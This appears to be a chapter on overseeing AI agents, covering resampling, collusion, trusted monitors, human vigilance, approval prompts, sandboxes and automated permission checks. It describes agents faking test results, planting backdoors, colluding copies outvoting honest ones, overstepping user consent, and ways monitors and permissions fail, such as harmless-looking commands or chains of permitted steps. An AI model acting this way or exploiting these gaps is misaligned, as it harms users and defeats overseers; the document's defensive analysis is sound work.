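Resampling means asking the same model to do the same task again and comparing or choosing among the outputs. It can reduce random error, such as an occasional mistake in adding up a column. It can also reduce the effect of occasional bad conduct, such as when a model that usually runs the tests only claims to have run them.

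For random error, the benefit depends on how much a model's answers vary around the right one. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 models to estimate quantities that nobody is likely to know exactly. Each answer's error has two parts: the model's average error on that question, and the amount by which this particular answer differs from the average. If S is the average squared size of the first part and R that of the second, averaging N answers leaves a squared error of

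S + R/N

Drawing more samples shrinks only the part of the error that varies between samples, which was small. The typical model's errors on the same question had a correlation of 0.91, so 30 samples were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced the typical error by 1.7%. If the answers to each question had been centered on the truth, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

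Letting the copies discuss their answers made their shared error harder to see. After three rounds of debate, their answers were 93% less spread out, but the shared error was unchanged. A user would have seen near-unanimous agreement on answers that were hardly more accurate than before.

These were fairly small models making rough estimates with their reasoning modes turned off. Resampling works better when a model often finds the right answer but sometimes makes mistakes. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, sampled eight answers per problem from models that could work with or without written reasoning. On one set of mathematics problems, voting removed about a quarter of the errors. With reasoning, the models were wrong less often, but their wrong answers matched more often. For the larger model, the chance that two wrong answers to the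 same mathematics problem matched rose from 30% to 49%.

If the right answer is in the minority, voting lowers accuracy. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. One sample is right 40% of the time, but a majority of nine is right only 27% of the time. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) describes such a case. On one test of checking altered mathematical solutions, voting cut a model's score from 76% to 32%. Repeating the whole vote may not expose the error. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), when one model's wrong plan won, it won again in a separate run in 24 of 25 cases.

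### Resampling a teammate that may defect

Researchers have studied resampling as a safeguard for AI agents. Suppose an agent misbehaves at random in 1% of samples, and a result is accepted only if two of three samples match. For a bad result to be accepted, the agent would have to misbehave in at least two samples, which happens about 0.03% of the time, and do so in the same way.

This works only if the samples vary independently. Suppose instead that one task in a hundred leads the agent to misbehave in every sample, perhaps because the task offers an easy way to cheat. The overall rate is again 1%, but on those tasks all three samples give the same bad result, and a hundred samples would too. An extreme case is an agent that always sabotages a particular customer's work.

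An overall rate of bad conduct can't distinguish these cases. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% across Gray Swan's 25 scenarios could mean that it cheats in 1 of 125 runs of every scenario, or in 1 of 5 runs of a single scenario and never in the others. In the first case, a majority vote among three matching samples would cut the rate to about 0.02%. In the second, the vote would cut the rate in that scenario only from 20% to about 10% if the agent always cheated in the same way.

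Someone who catches an agent misbehaving can rerun the same task many times to see how often the misbehavior recurs. Resampling will probably help with that task if the misbehavior almost never recurs, but the team needs a different safeguard if it recurs nearly every time. Recognizing the misbehavior in the first place requires some independent verification.

Picking one of several samples at random is no safer than drawing only one, and picking the most impressive can be riskier. With ten samples and a 1% rate of bad conduct, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one is bad. If faked test results look better than an honest report of failure, the user will pick a fake whenever there is one.

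Resampling also has to happen before the agent acts. Someone can compare bank transfers drafted by three copies, but if all three copies send the transfer, the supplier gets paid three times. If the copies write programs, comparing the programs' outputs on ordinary inputs won't reveal a backdoor that opens only for one password.

A deliberate defector might even exploit how alike copies are. If 18 agents can settle on a branch name without discussing it, copies that each intend to plant a flaw might choose the same flaw and outvote the honest copies. The branch names don't show that this would happen, but they make it unsafe to assume that copies need to communicate to coordinate.

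### Workers who cheat together

Collusion is the extreme case of shared error. It can occur in volunteer computing projects when one person controls many computers, or when volunteers agree to return the same false result. Canon, Jeannot and Weissman (2010), in *A Scheduling Algorithm for Defeating Collusion*, simulated 2,000 computers doing 500,000 jobs with a quorum of three. As the number of colluding groups rose from none to five, the share of accepted results that were correct fell to as little as 70%.

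Their later paper, *A Scheduling and Certification Algorithm for Defeating Collusion in Desktop Grids*, defines collusion as any match between wrong results, whether cheaters planned it or a bug caused it. The colluders in its model are hard to catch because they sometimes return correct results, communicate outside the system, and may cooperate with other groups.

The defense looks for groups of workers that tend to agree. It starts with each worker in a separate group and merges groups whose results keep matching. It uses how often the groups agree with each other to estimate the probability that a given set of workers has colluded. The server then estimates how likely each result for a job is to be correct, given which workers returned it. Three matching results from one suspicious group count for less than two from workers who rarely agree on anything false. If no result is likely enough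 to be correct, the server sends the job to another worker. It never gives a job to two workers at the same time, which makes it harder for cheaters to notice that they have the same one. In most simulations, this method accepted fewer wrong results than BOINC's standard replication and used less computing.

It assumes that there are so many possible answers that two honest workers will almost never make the same mistake, and that the largest group is honest. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI agents. Language models often make the same mistake, especially on questions with few options. And if nine copies of one model work alongside one independent agent, the copies will usually agree and form the largest group, so the server will accept their answer even when it is wrong.

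### What buys independence

Using models from different developers does surprisingly little to reduce shared errors. Among the frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between models from different developers and 0.40 between models from the same developer. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that, contrary to expectation, an auditor from another model family did not share fewer errors with the original judge. These results concern mistakes, and a disposition to defect may not be shared across developers in the same way. For example, models from two other companies might well outvote an agent that favors its own developer's products.

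Different training should help more, but developers seldom reveal enough about their data for users to choose models on that basis. Tieman and Markou looked for signs of different training in the models' writing, using a compression program to measure how many patterns two models' texts shared. The pairs that differed most had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. This is only a correlation, but it gives users a way to compare models other than by brand.

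Mixing strong and weak models also makes errors more independent. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of frontier models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier models doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were wrong more often, so on one of the two datasets the mixed group voted less accurately than the three best models. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a similar tradeoff. Mixed teams of five models with similar accuracy had 6.6% lower error than teams of copies, but none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the best model.

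Using different methods and information can remove a shared source of error altogether. Suppose a company wants to know its sales for the year. Three agents that add up the same invoices will all miss a sale that nobody invoiced. If one agent adds up the invoices and another adds up the bank deposits, the missing invoice will show up as a difference between the two totals. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers look for ways in which several parts could fail together and change the design to prevent them.

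This kind of independence is rare because there is often no second source of information. A program has one specification, and a mistake in it will mislead everyone who follows it. Many models learn from much of the same text. Independent workers also have to be kept apart, so they can't clear up each other's misunderstandings or build common ground.

Writing several versions of a program used to multiply the cost by the number of versions, so few projects outside safety-critical industries tried it. AI agents have made extra versions cheap, but the cheapest come from copies of one model, whose errors are the most alike. Checking that workers are independent takes further effort, because someone has to give them tasks with known answers and count how often they fail together. To confirm that joint failures happen less than once in ten thousand tasks, a team would need about 30,000 such tasks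 without a joint failure.

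## Monitoring by a trusted party

If Alice phoned a burglar on the way, a friend of Bob's in her passenger seat would hear the call, but Bob couldn't learn of it from his map. The friend is monitoring Alice, which means watching her conduct as it happens. Unlike someone who verifies a finished result, a monitor may notice harm in time to prevent it.

An overseer has to be able to act on a problem as well as notice it. Bob's friend, for example, has to hear the call and be able to warn him. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring and intervention as separate processes. Through monitoring, the overseer learns what a system is doing and what could go wrong. Intervention requires the opportunity and means to stop the system or change what it does.

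Members of cooperative teams also monitor each other to help. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traces who introduced, caught and fixed each error when people and AI agents ran X-ray experiments together. Between 59% and 68% of the corrections involved at least two participants. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while people checked whether the outputs made scientific sense. The lead agent introduced the most errors but also caught many of its own.

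When everyone on a team wants errors found, they explain what they are doing and admit mistakes. A monitor can't count on this help from a teammate that may be defecting, because that teammate may be trying to make its conduct look innocent.

### What makes a monitor trusted

A trusted monitor is a person or system that watches a teammate and that people trust for reasons independent of that teammate. Suppose Bob asks a friend to monitor his teammate Alice. He trusts the friend because he has known her for years. If Alice had recommended her, his trust in the friend would depend on his trust in Alice. Other independent reasons to trust a monitor include a long record that someone else has checked, or, if the monitor is a program, code simple enough for a person to read in full.

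In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) point out that some models of trust separate beliefs about a partner's competence from beliefs about its willingness to cooperate. A monitor needs some competence and some willingness to cooperate, but it can be hard to find one with both. The most capable AI models are often the newest, so people have had the least time to learn how they behave. An older model or a simple program may be easier to trust but less able to interpret what it monitors. AI developers use trusted models to monitor less trusted ones.

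### Whether a weaker monitor can watch a stronger worker

A bookkeeper's assistant who could never prepare a company's accounts can still see that a payment is going to a stranger. The argument for using a weaker monitor generalizes from cases like this. It has four premises:

1. Judging an action is easier than devising it.
2. The monitor sees enough to judge.
3. The monitor does not share the worker's failures.
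4. Someone acts on the monitor's alarms.

A flaw in plausible work can be harder to spot than an action that looks bad. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and passed them despite a hidden defect in two. Although the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions, participants resolved only 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

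Ability also mattered, with the six beginners resolving 17% of the hidden defects and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. They were reviewing finished code, and someone watching individual actions might recognize a forbidden one more easily. But four of the six tasks contained a flaw, which gave participants far more reason to be suspicious than most people who supervise an agent have.

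A monitor with good judgment can also fail because it doesn't see the information it needs. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of how well people use the running record of steps that many agents produce. Participants worked with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web on a person's behalf. In one case, the record listed three items added to a food order, and the participant believed it, although the cart in the browser held only two. On a task about the price of aquarium passes, the person and agent together got 10 of 12 attempts wrong.

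Participants found the record long and repetitive, so the researchers designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with the display, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. In an earlier study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process.

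Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that such records are often too long for a person to follow, and that an agent's account of its reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. An AI monitor could read a long record quickly but could not correct a false one. A monitor can rely more on records that the agent can't write or edit, such as a bank's own list of transfers.

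The premise that a monitor and a worker fail in different ways is doubtful if both are language models, because language models often make the same mistakes. A weaker model may have an advantage as a monitor, because its errors tend to overlap less with a strong model's. People don't share a model's training, but they can adopt its errors by listening to it, as the drone experiments below illustrate.

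Even a correct alarm is useless if it comes too late. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) reports that in 54 of 60 incidents in which AI agents failed, users had little or no chance to intervene before the action took effect. In 17 of 42, the agent's actions or their effects continued after users had tried to stop them. These figures are overestimates of how often intervention fails, because a failure that somebody stops in time is less likely to become a known incident. But they show that someone has to arrange the chance to intervene in advance, for example with an automated check that holds a coding agent's action until the action passes. Mirsky and colleagues point out that handing a decision to a person is also ineffective if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it.

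### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor can be accurate and still raise mostly false alarms, because bad actions are rare. Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is bad, and that the monitor catches 90% of bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. Among 100,000 actions, the expected numbers are:

| | Bad actions | Good actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
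| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are real, which is 8.3%, or about 1 in 12. In general, if b is the share of actions that are bad, h the share of bad actions that the monitor catches and f the share of good actions that it flags, the share of alarms that are real is

bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

The alarms are still informative, since a flagged action is about 83 times as likely to be bad as an average one. But reviewing 1,089 alarms at five minutes each would take about 91 hours, and 83 of those hours would go to actions that were fine.

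The person answering alarms also learns that they usually mean nothing. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of research on how people watch for rare events, describes this as probability matching. (This is Raymond Klein, not the Klein who wrote about joint activity.) Observers often start out expecting too many signals, then respond less and less until they respond as often as signals actually occur. An analysis of 30 earlier studies strongly supported this account.

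Those studies did not involve people answering a machine's alarms, but the same habit would make a monitor much less useful. Suppose a monitor catches 90 of 100 bad actions, and the person who receives its alarms comes to act on only 1 in 12, choosing no better than chance. On average, that person will stop only 7.5 of the 100 bad actions. A real person would probably choose better than chance, but only by giving each alarm some attention.

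For half the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to flag only about 0.09% of good actions instead of 1%. Raising the threshold for an alarm would achieve this, but the monitor would then miss more bad actions. Improving both rates at once requires a monitor that is better at telling good actions from bad.

A second monitor could recheck whatever the first one flags. If it had the same error rates and erred independently, 81 real alarms and about 10 false ones would remain, so 89% would be real. Two similar language models are unlikely to err independently. Alternatively, the original monitor could watch only the riskiest kinds of action. If 1 in 20 of those actions is bad, about five in six of its alarms will be real, but it will no longer catch bad actions of other kinds.

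### How long people can keep watching

During the Second World War, British airmen watching radar screens for German submarines missed signals they should have seen. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate why. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna et al., 2025) describes the test he built, in which a hand moved around a plain white dial in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. People watched it for two hours and reported the double jumps. Their accuracy fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

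Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, but urging people to pay closer attention had no effect. Psychologists still disagree about the cause, but Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe the decline itself as one of the most robust findings in their field.

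The disagreement matters for choosing a remedy. If observers become less able to tell signals from everything else, they need rest. If they see the signals as well as before but become more reluctant to report them, changing their expectations might help. Klein and Feltmate conclude that reluctance often increases over time and that some apparent losses of sensitivity are artifacts of how researchers calculated them, but they don't rule out real losses. In one experiment they describe, targets made up between 2% and 36% of displays. The more common the targets were, the more of them people reported, but false alarms also increased.

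This suggests mixing harmless test cases into the stream of alarms and telling the person afterward which ones they missed. The tests would make real signals less surprising and provide the kind of feedback that helped Mackworth's observers. But they would also add to the number of alarms, and would work only if they looked like real signals.

Long waits seem to slow people down even within a session. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues had 12 people supervise a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes and judge whether each significant change it made followed a rule (*Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, 2026). The changes came between 8 and 92 seconds apart, and people reacted more slowly after longer waits. An agent may work for hours or days without needing anyone, which is much longer than any wait in this study.

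Reliable machines make the problem worse. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* describes a flight simulation in which 40 people steered and managed fuel while an automated system checked for malfunctions. People were substantially worse at noticing the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it switched between high and low every ten minutes. A review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reports that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not prevent this. Training and instructions also fail to prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong.

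An agent that rarely fails gives its supervisor little practice at catching failures. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a meta-analysis that found a similar tradeoff, which researchers call the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. As machines took over more of a task, routine performance improved and people's workload fell, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse when they had to take over after a failure.

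Dissanayake and colleagues saw signs that a visible failure can revive attention, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 defects were seen by only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Many organizations depend on people to supervise their agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues in which 74% of 86 systems in use across 26 fields relied mainly on human evaluation. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. An agent's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much supervision it will need.

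Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating supervisors and training them to recognize their own fatigue. They also want organizations to help supervisors keep up the skills needed to take over. An AI monitor doesn't get bored, so it may be better suited to constant watching, but the person who receives its alarms hasn't been watching and may know little about the work.

### Drone teams with a misleading AI

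Adding people to watch an agent helps less if they all take advice from it. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) tested how people decide when an AI gives all of them the same bad advice. Seventeen people wore virtual-reality headsets that showed the view from a drone. Objects appeared on the ground one at a time, and each person had 2.5 seconds to decide whether the object was a target. A marker over the object showed an AI's classification, red for a target and blue for anything else. The participants knew that the AI could be wrong and that they should make up their own minds. After each decision they rated their confidence from 0 to 100, while electrodes on their scalps recorded brain activity.

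The researchers combined the individual answers into simulated teams, using every possible group of two, four, six or eight people. In dim light, when the AI was right, the majority in an eight-person team was right 99% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the majority was right 42.6% of the time, worse than a coin toss. Larger teams did slightly worse than pairs.

Giving more weight to confident members raised the figure only to 54.4%, because the AI had distorted their confidence too. Even when people were very confident, they were right only about 58% of the time.

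Baker and colleagues therefore looked for a signal that did not depend on what the members reported. For each person, they trained a program on brain activity from around the time the marker appeared, hoping to capture what the person had seen before the AI's advice affected the decision. An eight-person team that used only these programs' outputs was right 68.3% of the time. Adding the members' answers and stated confidence lowered this to 63.2%. Baker and colleagues argue that people who followed the bad advice had often registered the object correctly, since their brain responses still distinguished targets from other objects.

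Using the brain signals was no more accurate than relying on the best person in each team, who was right 82.6% of the time on average. A real team might not know in advance who that person was, although it could find out by testing its members on objects it had already identified.

Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, varied the AI's speed, again with 17 participants and always in dim light. A fast AI gave its opinion at once and was right 78% of the time. A slow AI took roughly a second or more and was right 90% of the time. The results on objects that the AI got wrong were:

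| | Fast AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Eight-person teams, giving quicker answers more weight | 74.1% | 100% |

Adding brain signals raised the eight-person teams' accuracy with the fast AI to 81.8%. With the slow AI, it raised the accuracy of four-person teams from 85.9% to 92.8%.

The researchers' explanation is that the delay gave people time to form their own view. The experiment can't establish this, because the slower AI was also more accurate. However, research on complacency suggests that people would rely more on the more accurate AI, and they followed its mistakes less often, which makes the timing explanation more plausible.

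The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Each person saw about 150 objects with each AI, so the slow AI would have been wrong on only about 15 of them. The more than 11.7 million simulated team decisions reuse the same 17 people's answers to the same objects. The program also selected the part of the session and the response times at which each person's signal was clearest, which may have inflated the results. The team members never spoke to each other in either experiment, and nobody has yet tested the method with a live team.

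Most workplaces won't fit their staff with electrodes, but the slow AI's results and the nurses' double-checks both support forming a view before reading the agent's explanation. Monitors could also write down their judgments before hearing each other's. This takes longer and is possible only when the action can wait.

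## Restricted permissions and approvals

Bob's remaining option is to decide in advance which roads he will follow Alice on. This is a permission, a rule enforced from outside the agent that sets which actions it can take, alone or with approval. Verification, replication and monitoring are ways to judge what a teammate has done or is doing, while a permission limits what can happen, equally so whether Alice is mistaken or treacherous.

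Klein and colleagues, in their list of ten challenges for machine teammates, discuss rules that limit what an agent may do as a way to make agents directable. They note that policies can regulate a system without "requiring the cooperation of the components" they govern. The signals and repairs that maintain a Basic Compact all need that cooperation, so permissions are one of the few forms of direction that still work on a defector. Permissions don't improve the work they allow, though, so an agent that can only write drafts can still write a bad one.

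### Least privilege and separation of privilege

The principle of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial on computer security, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, every program and user has only the privileges its job requires. An agent that prepares invoices needs to read sales records and write drafts, but not to read the payroll or send money, so a company that follows the principle withholds those last two permissions. If the agent turns out to be dishonest, it can still produce wrong invoices and misuse the sales records, but it can't transfer the company's money.

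Separation of privilege means that a lock needs two keys, held by different people. A safe-deposit box, for example, opens only with both the customer's key and the bank's. Two-person control is the everyday form of this principle. Many businesses require two signatures on a large payment, and the launch codes for a Titan missile were locked behind two padlocks so that one disloyal officer could not get them alone.

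Two keys protect against one defector but not against two who cooperate. They also protect less if the second keyholder simply goes along with the first, as many of the nurses did in their double-checks. A company that gives both keys to copies of the same AI model runs both risks, since copies tend to make the same mistakes. Even when everyone is honest, work has to wait whenever one keyholder is away.

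### Isolated workspaces

The most thorough limit is what Saltzer and Schroeder call complete isolation, in which neither information nor control can pass between compartments. Engineers approximate it for agents with a sandbox, a workspace that holds copies of the files the agent needs and has few or no connections to anything else. If the agent deletes every file in the sandbox, the originals survive. The agent can read a customer list but can't send it to anyone.

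A sandbox also blocks any legitimate work that needs access to something outside it, such as downloading a software package or publishing a web page. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic describes sandboxes for its coding agent, Claude Code, as safe but laborious. Someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation.

Isolation also ends when someone takes the results out of the sandbox. Any flaw the agent has hidden in a program leaves with it, so the finished work still needs independent verification.

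### Lists of allowed actions

A list of allowed actions lets the agent act on outside systems, but only in ways that someone has approved beforehand. A more specific list gives more protection. In one task from *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a user asks a banking agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent. The notice raises the rent by 100, so the agent has to change scheduled payment number 7 from 1,100 to 1,200. With the same tool, it could redirect payment number 6, the user's Spotify subscription, to a stranger's account. A list that names only the tool permits both changes, but also naming the payment and the amount would block the redirection.

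Sharma and colleagues built many such unneeded actions for 97 tasks and counted how many each kind of list allowed. They weighted the actions by possible harm, so that an irreversible transfer to a third party counted 27 times as much as an unneeded look at the user's own data. Lists of tool names allowed 36% of the weighted total, and exact lists allowed 0.2%. But the researchers wrote the exact lists from known solutions to the tasks, and a user who knew every step and amount in advance would have much less use for an agent.

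Users may not write good rules for themselves either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had people supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went too far. Participants either approved actions by hand, had help from an automated reviewer, or began by setting up four rules. In the first round, the people with rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved by hand and 19 points less than those with the reviewer. Only 16 people in that round had rules, so the first gap could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 40 points. People approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that their rules referred back to them. They may have assumed that their rules had already dealt with the dangerous cases, but the experiment can't show this.

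### Approval prompts

An agent can also stop and ask a person for approval. Saltzer and Schroeder call such a requirement a prescript, a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which creates an opportunity for human judgment. *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code originally asked for approval by default before every command and every change to a file. A careful person can stop almost any harm at such a prompt, including harm that nobody thought to put on a list. But the agent can't continue until someone answers, so nobody can leave it to do a large task unattended.

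Prompts also cause approval fatigue, meaning that after enough of them, people stop paying attention to what they approve. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of the prompts for individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the 97% doesn't prove that users were careless. Someone who rejects a plan may also just prefer another way of doing the work. But the contrast does show that users are willing to refuse an agent when they can judge what it proposes. A plan explains in words what the agent will do, while a prompt may show only a line of code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found uninformative prompts in 31 of them. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but whoever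 approves it authorizes everything in that script.

Anthropic then tested whether people notice a command that they should refuse. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it was measuring. At some point in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, while an automated check stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed the same.

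The automated check stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped only 6 that the check had allowed. It follows that both stopped 137 and both missed 110. Requiring both the check and a person to approve each command would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped only slightly, from 89.0% with the check alone to 89.6%. Two-person control would not have made human review reliable either, because two people who each independently miss 86.4% of dangerous commands will both miss about 75%.

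Anthropic sells the agent and published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. Its testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and someone guarding a company's real database might read more carefully. In the independent experiment with the simulated day, people who approved actions by hand let through only 40% of the overreaching ones. But more than a third of the actions in that experiment were overreaching, while Anthropic's testers each saw a single dangerous command, sometimes after dozens of harmless ones. Research on vigilance suggests that people miss more of what they seldom see. Dangerous commands are rare in ordinary work, so Anthropic's experiment is probably more realistic in this respect.

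Careful people also approve agents' actions without a close look outside experiments. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Knowing about the danger didn't seem to help. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, which they did because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions. Developers who inspected the exact changes an agent had made to the code were more careful with several risky types of action.

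The same drift may affect people who approve finished work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' proposed changes to public software projects. They approved 30.1% of these changes in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. They also wrote 22% fewer comments on the code in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over this period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient across the board. The agents may have improved, in which case some of the extra approvals were justified.

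### Automated checks before an action

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most prompts with an AI model that decides whether each action can go ahead. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is now the built-in starting mode on every plan. An action passes through up to three steps:

1. Reading files and editing them inside the project go ahead without a check, since a programmer can review and undo the edits later.
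2. Other actions, such as running commands, go to a fast filter that errs toward blocking.
3. If the filter objects, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning about it before deciding.

The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. When the model blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

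In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second look reduced this to 0.4% but also let more harm through. Anthropic found that the full check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Usually the model had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

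Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, assessing how much harm each contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

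Nobody graded the unflagged sessions, so these percentages don't measure the rate of harm per session. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions with five serious incidents, and the safety systems flagged 80 manual sessions and 208 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones. The percentages would almost exactly match those Anthropic reported, even though the two modes were equally safe. People also chose their own mode, so the tasks may have differed. The comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with the testers, though both favor the automated check.

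Independent tests give a less flattering picture. Sharma and colleagues measured auto mode and four research systems, all with Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions. They recorded the share of unneeded actions each allowed, weighted by harm, and how many ordinary tasks an agent completed with and without the system:

| System | How it decides | Unneeded actions allowed | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
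|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | A model compares each action with the request | 8% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | It follows a plan made in advance and tracks where data came from | 9% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | It writes rules and updates them as results arrive | 10% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | It writes rules once, before the agent starts | 11% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Auto mode | A model looks for destructive, irreversible or outward-reaching actions | 30% | 92.4% | 89.0% |

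Auto mode interfered little with honest work, but it restricted the agent only slightly more than a bare list of tool names did. Its 30% is not strictly comparable with the other figures, because the researchers could score only the actions that the agent attempted. Auto mode also has a narrower purpose than the others, since it doesn't try to block an action just because the task doesn't need it.

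The other weakness is that a harmless-looking command can do harm. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears away temporary files before rebuilding a program. Which files it deletes depends on instructions stored in the project, so it may remove only the temporary files or also the program's source code and history. A check that reads only the command can't tell which will happen. In the paper's tests with harm hidden in this way, 62.7% of tasks run under auto mode ended in harm. The tests used a small OpenAI model for the check in place of Anthropic's own, so the exact figure may not apply to the product.

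### Reversible and delayed actions

Wu, Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by running the command before deciding whether to allow it. Their system, Caper, saves a copy of the agent's workspace, disconnects it from the network and runs the command without showing the agent the output. It then gives a separate model a short list of what the command did, such as which files it changed or what it tried to send. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves, and otherwise restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

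Replacing Claude Code's built-in check with Caper, using the same models as before, reduced harm from 62.7% to 6.9% in the tests with hidden dangers and from 14.8% to 10.0% on a more varied set of 682 tasks. The list of effects also made the approving model block honest work less often. Each hidden danger had a harmless twin with the same request and command. The model blocked 61.8% of these twins without the list and 1.0% with it.

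On the varied tasks, in the researchers' own setup, Caper reduced harmful outcomes from 19.7% to 6.7%, but the share of tasks the agent completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 48.6%. The agent more often declined a task or stopped to ask.

Undoing harm afterward works less well than testing an action first. Wu, Chen and colleagues also tried YoloFS, a file system that makes changes in a temporary area and then shows the agent a summary so that the agent can reverse any damage. In the tests with hidden dangers, 35.3% of tasks still ended in harm. The agent that ran the command also had to decide whether to undo it, and in 36 of the 102 tasks it never undid anything. An agent that caused the damage on purpose would have even less reason to reverse it.

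Some actions can't be undone. Once an agent has sent a password to an outsider, restoring the files doesn't make the password secret again. Delaying such actions gives people time to cancel them. An email program can hold each message for ten minutes, and a bank can hold a transfer to a new recipient until the next morning. The delay helps only if someone checks the message or transfer before it goes out, and it rules out work that can't wait.

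### Harm made of permitted steps

If a company lets an agent make payments of up to $1,000 without approval, the agent can send ten payments of $900 to the same stranger without breaking the rule, and the company loses $9,000. A limit on the daily total would prevent this loss, but other harmful combinations of permitted actions are harder to foresee. For example, an agent at a clinic may need to read patients' records to prepare a summary and to send email to arrange appointments. Each permission is reasonable, but together they allow the agent to email the records to anyone.

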